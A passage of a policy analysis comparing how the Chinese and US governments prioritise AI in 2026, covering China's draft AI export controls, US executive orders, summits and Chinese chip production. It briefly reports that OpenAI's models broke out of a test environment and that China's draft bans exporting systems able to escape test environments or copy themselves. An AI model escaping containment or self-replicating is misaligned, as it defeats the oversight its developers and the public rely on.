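American officials had used the first threshold, for training calculations, in their own rules. No released Chinese model had reached it by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. The second threshold, for parameters, is a better measure of Chinese models. Laboratories short of compute often build a very large model but use only a small part of it for each task, so a count of training calculations understates the model's ability. Four Chinese models, including K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The third condition could cover almost any model, since even a small, cheap one might enter the top ten through popularity alone.

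The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, applies the 2 trillion limit to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security. ChinaTalk and Colville treat models trained on important data as a separate item on the list, which would make the size limit apply much more widely.

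The effect on a company depends on how its model reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry explained the main cases to the state news agency Xinhua:

| How a restricted model goes abroad | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, a website or a connection from their own software | Nothing |
| The company runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which may be automatic |
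| The company publishes it as open source | An automatic licence |
| The company installs it elsewhere abroad, for example on a customer's servers | An ordinary licence |

Technology that is already public is exempt. Anyone abroad can therefore keep using K3's published weights, but Moonshot would need a licence to transfer its unpublished training code. Its next large model would also need a licence, even if only an automatic one. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

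The ministry promised to issue automatic licences almost immediately. Colville points out that China has never used them for technology. For goods they usually take ten working days, and in April 2025 slow licensing crippled the world's supply of Chinese rare earths without a formal ban. Colville adds that the draft might restrict DeepInfer, software that makes models run faster, because it supports a model that led a popular usage ranking. DeepSeek released DeepInfer four days after the draft was published.

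Some of the rules have applied since 16 October, when companies had to start registering exports of any listed technology, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to an account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration took them at most six days, so for now the procedure looks like a way to monitor exports. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is leaving the supply of open models alone while making clear that it can cut it off.

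### What the draft protects

Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defend the list as routine, since China used to import most of its technology and now exports a good deal. The spokesperson instead said the aim was to keep AI that writes malicious software away from terrorists and other hostile groups. The outright bans fit this explanation fairly well. They cover systems that are very good at generating malicious code, escaping from a closed test environment or copying themselves, as well as AI agents built for the armed forces and central government.

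The draft suggests that officials are thinking about loss of control, since an AI that escapes its test environment and copies itself is close to what Western researchers mean by the term. But the draft bans only the export of such systems, and a government that mainly feared losing control would also restrict building them at home.

Other entries in the draft are hard to explain by safety. They restrict new designs for AI chips, technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation systems for languages spoken in China. The first two restrictions protect Chinese know-how. The last may have more to do with the Party's concern about minority regions.

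The government designed the exemptions to avoid disrupting Chinese AI companies where they still depend on other countries. The companies would get automatic licences to run their own data centres abroad, have their chips made in foreign factories and do research with foreign partners. In July, Xi had urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Three months later, his commerce ministry used national security to justify 23 new controls, although it made them much looser than the American ones.

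### Who may buy a Chinese AI company

The draft is stricter about ownership. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the NDRC led a security review, and the companies had to undo the sale. Beijing relied on its power to review foreign investment. The October announcement requires a Chinese technology owner to register before coming under foreign control, and ChinaTalk expects the final rules to require an export licence in such cases, even for a company that has moved its headquarters abroad.

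China set a partial precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the same catalogue while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The new rule is much broader, because it reaches start-ups little known outside the industry.

This has a drawback for Chinese AI. A sale to an American company was one of the few ways for a founder to escape the buy-back clauses in Chinese venture deals. Some founders may now move abroad earlier, before they have any technology on the list. The announcement covers sales of technology, licences to foreign users and changes of ownership. It does not mention researchers who take a job or a trip abroad, but the ministry can add other cases by notice.

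### Washington's rule on rented computing

Chinese companies had been getting around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November bases the licence requirement on who uses a chip as well as where it is. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

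The rule will be hard to enforce because a data-centre operator may not know who is behind a customer. Huawei, for example, obtained TSMC's chips through a shell company. Even so, Chinese companies took the rule seriously. Moonshot reportedly expects much longer waits between its major models if it loses access to foreign data centres altogether.

At the same time, Washington was cracking down on distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the cost of working out good answers itself. Chip controls can't prevent this because only text crosses the border, and answers collected for distillation look like any others.

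The two governments now control almost opposite things. Washington was willing to let some H200 chips go to China but wanted to stop Chinese companies from using better chips remotely. Beijing proposed to let foreigners use its models remotely while controlling transfers of the models themselves. Each is protecting what it thinks the other lacks. The Chinese draft would also leave Chinese models open to distillation by anyone with an account, which suggests that officials worry more about losing the methods used to build the models than about losing their outputs.

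### Three summits and a dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in mid-May, the two governments said they would start official talks on AI. Sheehan expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead for the United States and saw Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart on trade, as the natural choice for China. China's foreign ministry had led its side in an earlier round in 2024. Putting Bessent and He in charge would give the talks more senior leaders but tie them to trade bargaining, and so to a truce whose main terms expire in January 2027.

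Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations just before the second meeting, in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a channel for warnings about serious incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said China had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. Xinhua was still writing "AI" in November. Berkowitz notes that neither side had explained what sort of incident would justify using the channel.

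In November Bessent said the dialogue was established but the two countries were still setting up the warning channel. He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sheehan had recommended much the same topic in the spring, because both countries face some of the same threats and can share test methods without making commitments to each other. Sheehan thinks what each government does at home matters more than any agreement between them.

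The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on data centres took effect. Xi had broken decades of custom to greet Trump at the airport. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but nobody announced a breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

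He also told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The wording is also vague. "Major" is undefined, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has taken part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies. He said commanders under pressure may come to rely on machines unless their governments set clear limits.

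By the end of November, the dialogue had a name, senior sponsors and a sensible first subject, but it had produced no written commitment that either side could hold the other to.

### The five tests in late 2026

The evidence for the first test, the leaders' attention, is stronger than in any earlier period. Xi spoke about AI in public at length and raised it with Trump. Ding Xuexiang invited foreign executives to support WAICO when he met them in October, according to Xinhua. Much of this was diplomacy, in which AI is an attractive subject for Chinese leaders. But Xi's remarks at the science conference were for a Chinese audience, so he had no diplomatic reason to dwell on AI there.

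WAICO is new, but it works on other countries' access to AI and has no authority over Chinese laboratories. Within China, the commerce ministry gained influence. Sheehan's guide from the spring lists it only among the "other relevant orgs", but by October it had written the draft that Chinese laboratories had most reason to fear. This suggests that Beijing increasingly sees AI as a strategic asset to be guarded like rare earths, though the same announcement also covers solar panels and gene therapies.

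There is little new evidence on funding. According to The Standard, the October guidelines promise more computing power without naming a sum, and their clearest message about money is a threat to officials who waste it.

Beijing's draft controls mostly avoided a choice between guarding its best models and letting its companies spread them, because automatic licences keep both options open. The controls are therefore weak evidence of what it would sacrifice. On ownership, the leaders put national control ahead of what AI founders wanted, as they had with the H200, and Chinese start-ups lost some of their access to foreign buyers and capital. The harm to Chinese AI as a whole is probably small so far.

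The fifth test is what kind of AI the leaders want, and the answer has become less clear. Xi talked in Shanghai about AI "moving from the digital world into the physical world", and the October guidelines dwell on cars, phones and humanoid robots. Yet the commerce ministry applied its controls to the largest and highest-ranked models, which the five-year plan had treated with little urgency in March. Officials may have come to value frontier models more after K3. They may also have noticed that foreigners valued them more, in which case they were protecting a useful export and bargaining chip without expecting the models to transform China soon.

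## What the United States government did, and how the two states compare

American officials talk about an AI race far more openly than Chinese ones do. In July 2025 President Trump said it would be American policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to TIME. The same day, his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". In the introduction, the administration promised to win "just like we won the space race", as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025). Unlike the space race, the American government's work on AI has so far had neither a clear goal nor a very large federal budget.

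### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, writes that the administration treated AI dominance as a foundation of national security. But it left most of the work to companies. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the government's job is to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish". The administration told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose laws might make that funding less effective. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, opened under President Biden.

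Much of the plan is about adoption. The White House said "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, was holding back the benefits of AI, and proposed centres where companies could test AI tools quickly. It also wanted defence and intelligence agencies to compare regularly how widely American and rival security services were using AI. The plan names an agency for most of its recommendations but seldom gives a date or a sum of money. It resembles the AI passages of China's five-year plan in this respect.

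Four months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order creating the government's own large AI project, the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, is to connect their supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform. Scientists will use it to train specialised models and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. The order gave the energy secretary 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one problem.

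Seven clauses of the order make the work depend on available appropriations, because only Congress can fund a programme that a president creates. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis has 26, including fusion power, water supplies for energy and digitising old nuclear records. Most of the 26 grew out of research the laboratories were already doing.

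Much of the money also came from existing funds. When IFP wrote its analysis, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited bids for another $294 million, mostly from its regular budget. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, which would help run three new AI supercomputers. It proposed to take the money from funds that Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The same request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13 percent, or $1.1 billion, and its environmental research by 54 percent. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* nevertheless calls AI a primary focus of the office.

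Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee instead recommended at most about $468 million for related work. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

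The Department of Energy had selected 297 Genesis Mission projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the larger projects shared $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. This is a useful science programme, but nothing in it resembles a crash effort to build AGI.

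### Security orders in the summer of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to show certain new models to the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. Participation is voluntary, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also requires agencies to write cybersecurity standards and methods for evaluating advanced systems, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

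Four days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and the memorandum as a turn towards caution after a period in which companies were fairly free to do as they chose. That describes the order well, but the memorandum is mostly about speed, and its caution is as much about the companies' power over the government as about the dangers of AI.

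The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It requires agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", to write a plan for secure computing centres within 90 days, and to speed up purchasing within 120 days. They must also ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly break these policies. Waivers last no more than a year.

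The government was already in a dispute of this kind with Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Having the best AI was therefore not the government's only priority. Anthropic makes some of the strongest models in the world, and the Pentagon gave up some access to them to keep full control over how it uses AI.

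Another June measure did the country more harm. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. The reported reason for the order was the models' skill at hacking. Anthropic had said that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

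Whether such an order protects anyone depends on what the excluded users can get instead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a fixed yearly rate, so its expected wait is one divided by that rate. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while ordinary defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. Restricting the AI model then gives attackers the capability for longer than defenders. These rates are assumptions, and Commey warns that the result doesn't prove release is better, because a restriction can still stop many unskilled criminals.

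Within weeks, Chinese users had a partial substitute in Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The order therefore withheld some capability from China, but at least as much from a hospital in an allied country.

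### The accord and the task force

In September Trump was still calling the risks of AI to humanity "a hoax", according to MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The same day he told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they meant AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026).

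The accord began to have practical effects in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These are still promises, and a company that broke one would probably face political pressure rather than a fine.

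### The two states on the five tests

| Test | China | United States | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' attention | Two Politburo study sessions on AI alone, and Xi's speech in Shanghai | Frequent speeches and posts by Trump, and a series of presidential orders | Xinhua, TIME, White House |
| Coordinating bodies | The NDRC, under a member of the Standing Committee | The science adviser for Genesis, the Treasury for talks with China, a new task force under the intelligence director | Sheehan, White House, Washington Examiner |
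| Public money | A national AI fund of $8.2 billion, plus larger funds that AI shares with other industries | Over $5 billion committed to Genesis by federal agencies, and $1.2 billion refused by Congress | Wang, FedScoop |
| Goals given up | Faster progress, when Beijing kept most H200 chips out | Foreign sales and allies' trust, when Washington restricted Anthropic's models | CNA, Woodward and Rogoyski |
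| The AI sought | Wide use in industry and services, with general AI as something to explore | "The most powerful AI systems in the world", used widely | State Council, AGORA |

The two leaders give AI similar amounts of attention, but in different ways. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he put AI first among the subjects the two countries should discuss and asked that it stay "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump mentioned AI only in passing at the welcome. He had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Trump talks about AI constantly but wants no change in policy, so his talk is fairly weak evidence that AI is a priority. The June memorandum is better evidence, because it gave named officials deadlines of three or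 four months.

Neither country has put one powerful person in charge of all AI policy. Clayton's task force comes closest, and unlike Ding Xuexiang's science commission, it deals only with AI. But it was two months old in December, and the energy, commerce, defence and treasury departments still run their own AI programmes.

The sums in the table are not comparable. The Chinese fund buys shares in companies over many years, while the American agencies are paying for research and may be counting work they had planned anyway. Neither figure covers military spending properly. The Chinese state probably puts more money into AI companies than the US government does once local funds, state banks and state-owned enterprises are included, but nobody has measured the two states' funding in the same way since 2020.

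Official terms for the AI each government wants are as ambiguous in Washington as in Beijing. Since the September order, American officials have used "Super Intelligence" for ordinary machine learning. ExecutiveGov reports, for example, that a team in Illinois "will use SI" to find ways of extracting rare earths. A Chinese analyst who counted the phrase in federal documents could easily conclude that the Department of Energy was building superhuman AI in 297 places. Some Americans make roughly the same mistake with *tongyong*.

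### State priority and national effort

The five tests measure how high a government ranks AI, not national effort, which is everything the government and the private sector spend and build. Priority and effort differ widely in the United States, where private investors put about $285 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Federal agencies' whole Genesis commitment, even if spent in a single year, would be less than 2 percent of that.

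The companies' size explains much of this. Jernite, Chen and colleagues calculate in *China's AI Policies*, an unfinished draft survey, that the ten largest American listed companies made up 34 percent of the stock market's value in June 2026, and that all ten were technology firms with major stakes in AI. Adding other AI companies, including the unlisted OpenAI and Anthropic, brings the share to about 38 percent. A similar list for China comes to about 23 percent. American AI would therefore get enormous sums even under a president indifferent to it. Trump also has a domestic reason to support AI, since much of American economic growth now depends on it.

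BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimates that China will add almost six times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, VandeHei reports. Chinese AI companies also pay much less for power, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, quoted by MyJoyOnline. This helps Chinese AI, but China is also building power stations for its factories, cars and homes, so the construction is weak evidence of how high its leaders rank AI.

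China's electricity advantage is also worth less while the country is short of chips. A gigawatt of spare power could run about 1.4 million H200s, not counting cooling, while the H200s that Beijing would reportedly admit need less than 140 megawatts. American companies have the opposite problem, with plenty of chips and too little power. If Chinese factories start making good AI chips in large numbers, cheap electricity will matter much more.

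### Rival readings of the comparison

Jernite and colleagues argue that the Chinese state directs its industry, while the American state depends on its companies. Beijing uses state-owned enterprises, funds and five-year plans to spread support across many firms. Washington's strongest tools, such as contracts and security designations, mostly affect a few very large companies, so it can amplify or interrupt what they do. In June, one letter to one company took two of the world's best models offline, which fits this argument well.

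The draft's evidence is good on how the two states work but weaker on how high a priority AI is for each. China also steers its steel and solar panel industries by plan, so its planning for AI may be habit. Chinese companies made the decisions that produced DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, and the draft shows how much else happens outside the state's plans. It counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, against four American ones, although this leaves out American companies that keep their large models closed.

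VandeHei argues that China wants AI everywhere in its economy, while America wants to have the most powerful AI first. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute makes a more careful version of this argument. She told MyJoyOnline that "AI isn't the moon landing" and that China could gain a great deal from cheap, widely used models even if America stays ahead. The two countries do differ in emphasis, but VandeHei overstates the difference. He treats China's 90 percent target, which covers devices and agents, as a share of the economy. He also says that "America has nothing like this", but adoption is a large theme of the Action Plan and the first heading of the June memorandum.

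Arcesati disagrees that Beijing is running a different race from the United States. She says China "very much sees it as a race" and thinks it should be the leading force in AI because it regards AI as a way to gain power. Her view is compatible with Lee's, since a government can want to lead in AI and expect to do so through factories and exports. But it contradicts the conclusion that China has no interest in overtaking the United States.

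The record of the last two years best fits a third view, that neither state is behaving as if it were in an all-out race. Washington approved sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing kept most of them out. Congress refused $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and quantum computing, less than half a percent of what private investors spent in a year. The Pentagon quarrelled with one of its best suppliers, and the Commerce Department shut off that supplier's best models. Beijing has warned its officials against rushing in, and spent the autumn writing export rules for Chinese companies.

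Someone who believes in the race can reply that this standard is too high, because hardly any government goes all out in peacetime. The United States has also limited chip exports for four years, at some cost to its own companies, and the June memorandum has a classified annex whose contents are unknown. These fair points suggest that both governments rank AI very high, perhaps near the top. But the all-out race is between American companies, with a few Chinese laboratories close behind.

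### How Washington uses Beijing's priorities

In Washington, claims about how badly China wants AI are mostly used in arguments about American policy. In September, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and alarmed many people, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. TechCentral.ie reported both remarks in *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked more soberly what it would mean for America's allies if the United States slowed down and China did not.

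The argument against regulation was already familiar. The free-market R Street Institute welcomed the 2025 plan under the headline *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Others have wanted the state to do more. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A year later the White House compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, though Genesis has different aims and much less money.

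Supporters of export controls rely on the same belief, as Jake Sullivan did in 2022. But Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, and Dario Amodei, who opposes such sales, both hold it, so it can't settle whether to restrict exports. That depends on the narrower question of whether Chinese chipmakers would improve more slowly if their customers could buy from Nvidia.

In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that, according to an American official, this matched private thinking inside Xi's government. If so, Beijing has its own reason to want limits. But TechCentral.ie also quotes Chen calling AI "the main battleground" of global competition, so people in Washington can cite him as evidence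 either that Beijing wants limits or that it is set on competing.

### If Washington is wrong about Beijing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint to win such a race could start one. They see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose. Either country might go to war, or come close, if it feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. And whichever country built superintelligence first might not be able to control it. They qualify the danger of war, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Loss of control could happen whoever wins, so it would be the worst result of a race started by mistake.

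Aalok Mehta of CSIS told TechCentral.ie that the two countries are stuck in "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels", one between laboratories and one between governments. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Whether this describes the two governments depends on what Beijing wants. If China's leaders would use an American pause to pull ahead, Mehta is right, and only an agreement with strong enforcement could help. If they would rather slow down too, perhaps for the reasons Chen gave, then each side's best choice is to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do so, and inspections or shared testing could help build that trust.

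The two governments have little trust in each other so far. The Los Angeles Times reports that senior American officials doubt anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Jonathan Czin of Brookings says that Chinese officials suspect any talk of restraint is "just going to be a trap" to slow China down. If the American government is convinced that Beijing is racing, it has little reason to find out whether this distrust could change.

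The opposite mistake would also be harmful. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, and several founders of Chinese laboratories want AGI whatever the Politburo thinks. If American companies stopped for a year and the Chinese ones carried on, the Chinese would probably take the lead even if Xi cared only about factories. The case for American speed therefore depends more on what Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba can do, and less on Beijing's priorities, than its supporters suggest. Beijing's priorities matter more for whether a joint slowdown is possible, because Xi could order these companies to stop.

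The argument against regulation is the weakest of those that rely on China. China already had registration and security checks for chatbots, and the process Washington adopted in the summer is similar, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Chinese checks mostly concern political content, so they are not a model for American safety rules, but they show that Beijing doesn't think every rule means losing the race. The American rule is also light. Even if every developer waited the full 30 days, the delay would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead. The delays would not add up across models, because a laboratory can work on its next model while the government tests the last one.

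## Do restrictions slow China for good or only for a time?

American controls on AI chips are four years old, and analysts still disagree about whether they work. The controls could slow China's chip factories, the laboratories that build its best models, and the data centres that run those models for the public. China's chipmakers are years behind, but its best models are only months behind, so an analyst who looks at only one of these gaps can easily call the policy a success or a failure.

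### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers, because Huawei's main new chip, the Ascend 950, does only about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which would give Huawei just under 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

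Other Chinese companies add a little to Huawei's output. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it needs the same factories and scarce memory as Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI computing output, which would make the national total equivalent to around 1.1 million H100s.

The 879,000 foreign chips that Washington approved in early 2026 would have nearly doubled this supply, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. Beijing kept most of them out, so the American controls don't explain all of China's shortage.

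### Memory, factories and lithography

High-bandwidth memory is now the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for each Ascend model probably comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
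| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

By these numbers, the chips with foreign memory supply a little over two fifths of Huawei's computing output this year. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

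Epoch AI's projections show China narrowing the gap with Nvidia, but very slowly. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it pairs 2.7 times as much arithmetic with each gigabyte. Together these make a gap of nearly 200 times in computing power. By 2028 China's largest memory maker, CXMT, should have expanded enough to cut the memory gap to 11 times, but better Nvidia chips will raise the difference in arithmetic per gigabyte to 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

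Smuggling would make little difference. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's newer designs don't remove the memory limit either. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year, but admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand. Inc. Russia, a Russian business magazine, reports that the new chip carries 288 gigabytes of memory. That is three times as much as in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, so the same supply of memory would make only a third as many chips.

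SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slow and causes more errors. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. According to an essay published by Asia Society, SMIC's 5-nanometre chips cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and the share that work is about a third of TSMC's. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, according to Tom's Hardware, while TSMC needs about three months for similar chips.

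Poor yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are bigger. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. A chip of 800 square millimetres has nearly six times the area, all of which must be free of defects, so its yield is 0.7 to the power of nearly six, or 12 percent. This probably explains why Huawei shrank each of the two main pieces of silicon in its chip from about 665 square millimetres to 400. At the same defect rate, that would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent, though the chip is weaker.

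For now, SMIC can probably make enough Ascend silicon to use up the available memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in September 2025 that SMIC's advanced factories would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend parts a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. If memory becomes plentiful, factory capacity may again limit production.

China is working on its own lithography machines. Scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine using parts from older ASML equipment, according to CSIS. A prototype is a long way from a machine that a factory can run all day, and Epoch AI doesn't expect such machines to matter until after 2030. Chinese state media prefer to cite Shanghai Micro Electronics, whose machines have processed more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit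 more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). But the new platform the company displayed in November is a dry machine, which prints coarser patterns than the machines SMIC uses for its advanced chips.

Huawei's best hope is to stack circuits instead of shrinking them. Its Kirin 9050 phone chip, now in mass production, has two layers of logic and 53.5 percent more transistors in the same area, according to company figures in Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). The American controls do little to stop this, since they leave out most of the machines that bond the layers. But a phone chip is small and runs cool, which makes it easier to stack than an AI chip, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia will probably stack denser layers in 2028.

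Chinese chipmaking is therefore where the controls have done most, and their effect looks likely to last at least until 2030.

### How far behind the best models are

These effects are much harder to see in Chinese models. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, adjusted for how hard each test is. By this measure, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

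Other measurements from 2026 are narrower. CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, on hacking tasks only. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though most of the leading open models are Chinese.

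Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as ending Washington's comfortable belief that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The summary in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the new gap at a couple of weeks.

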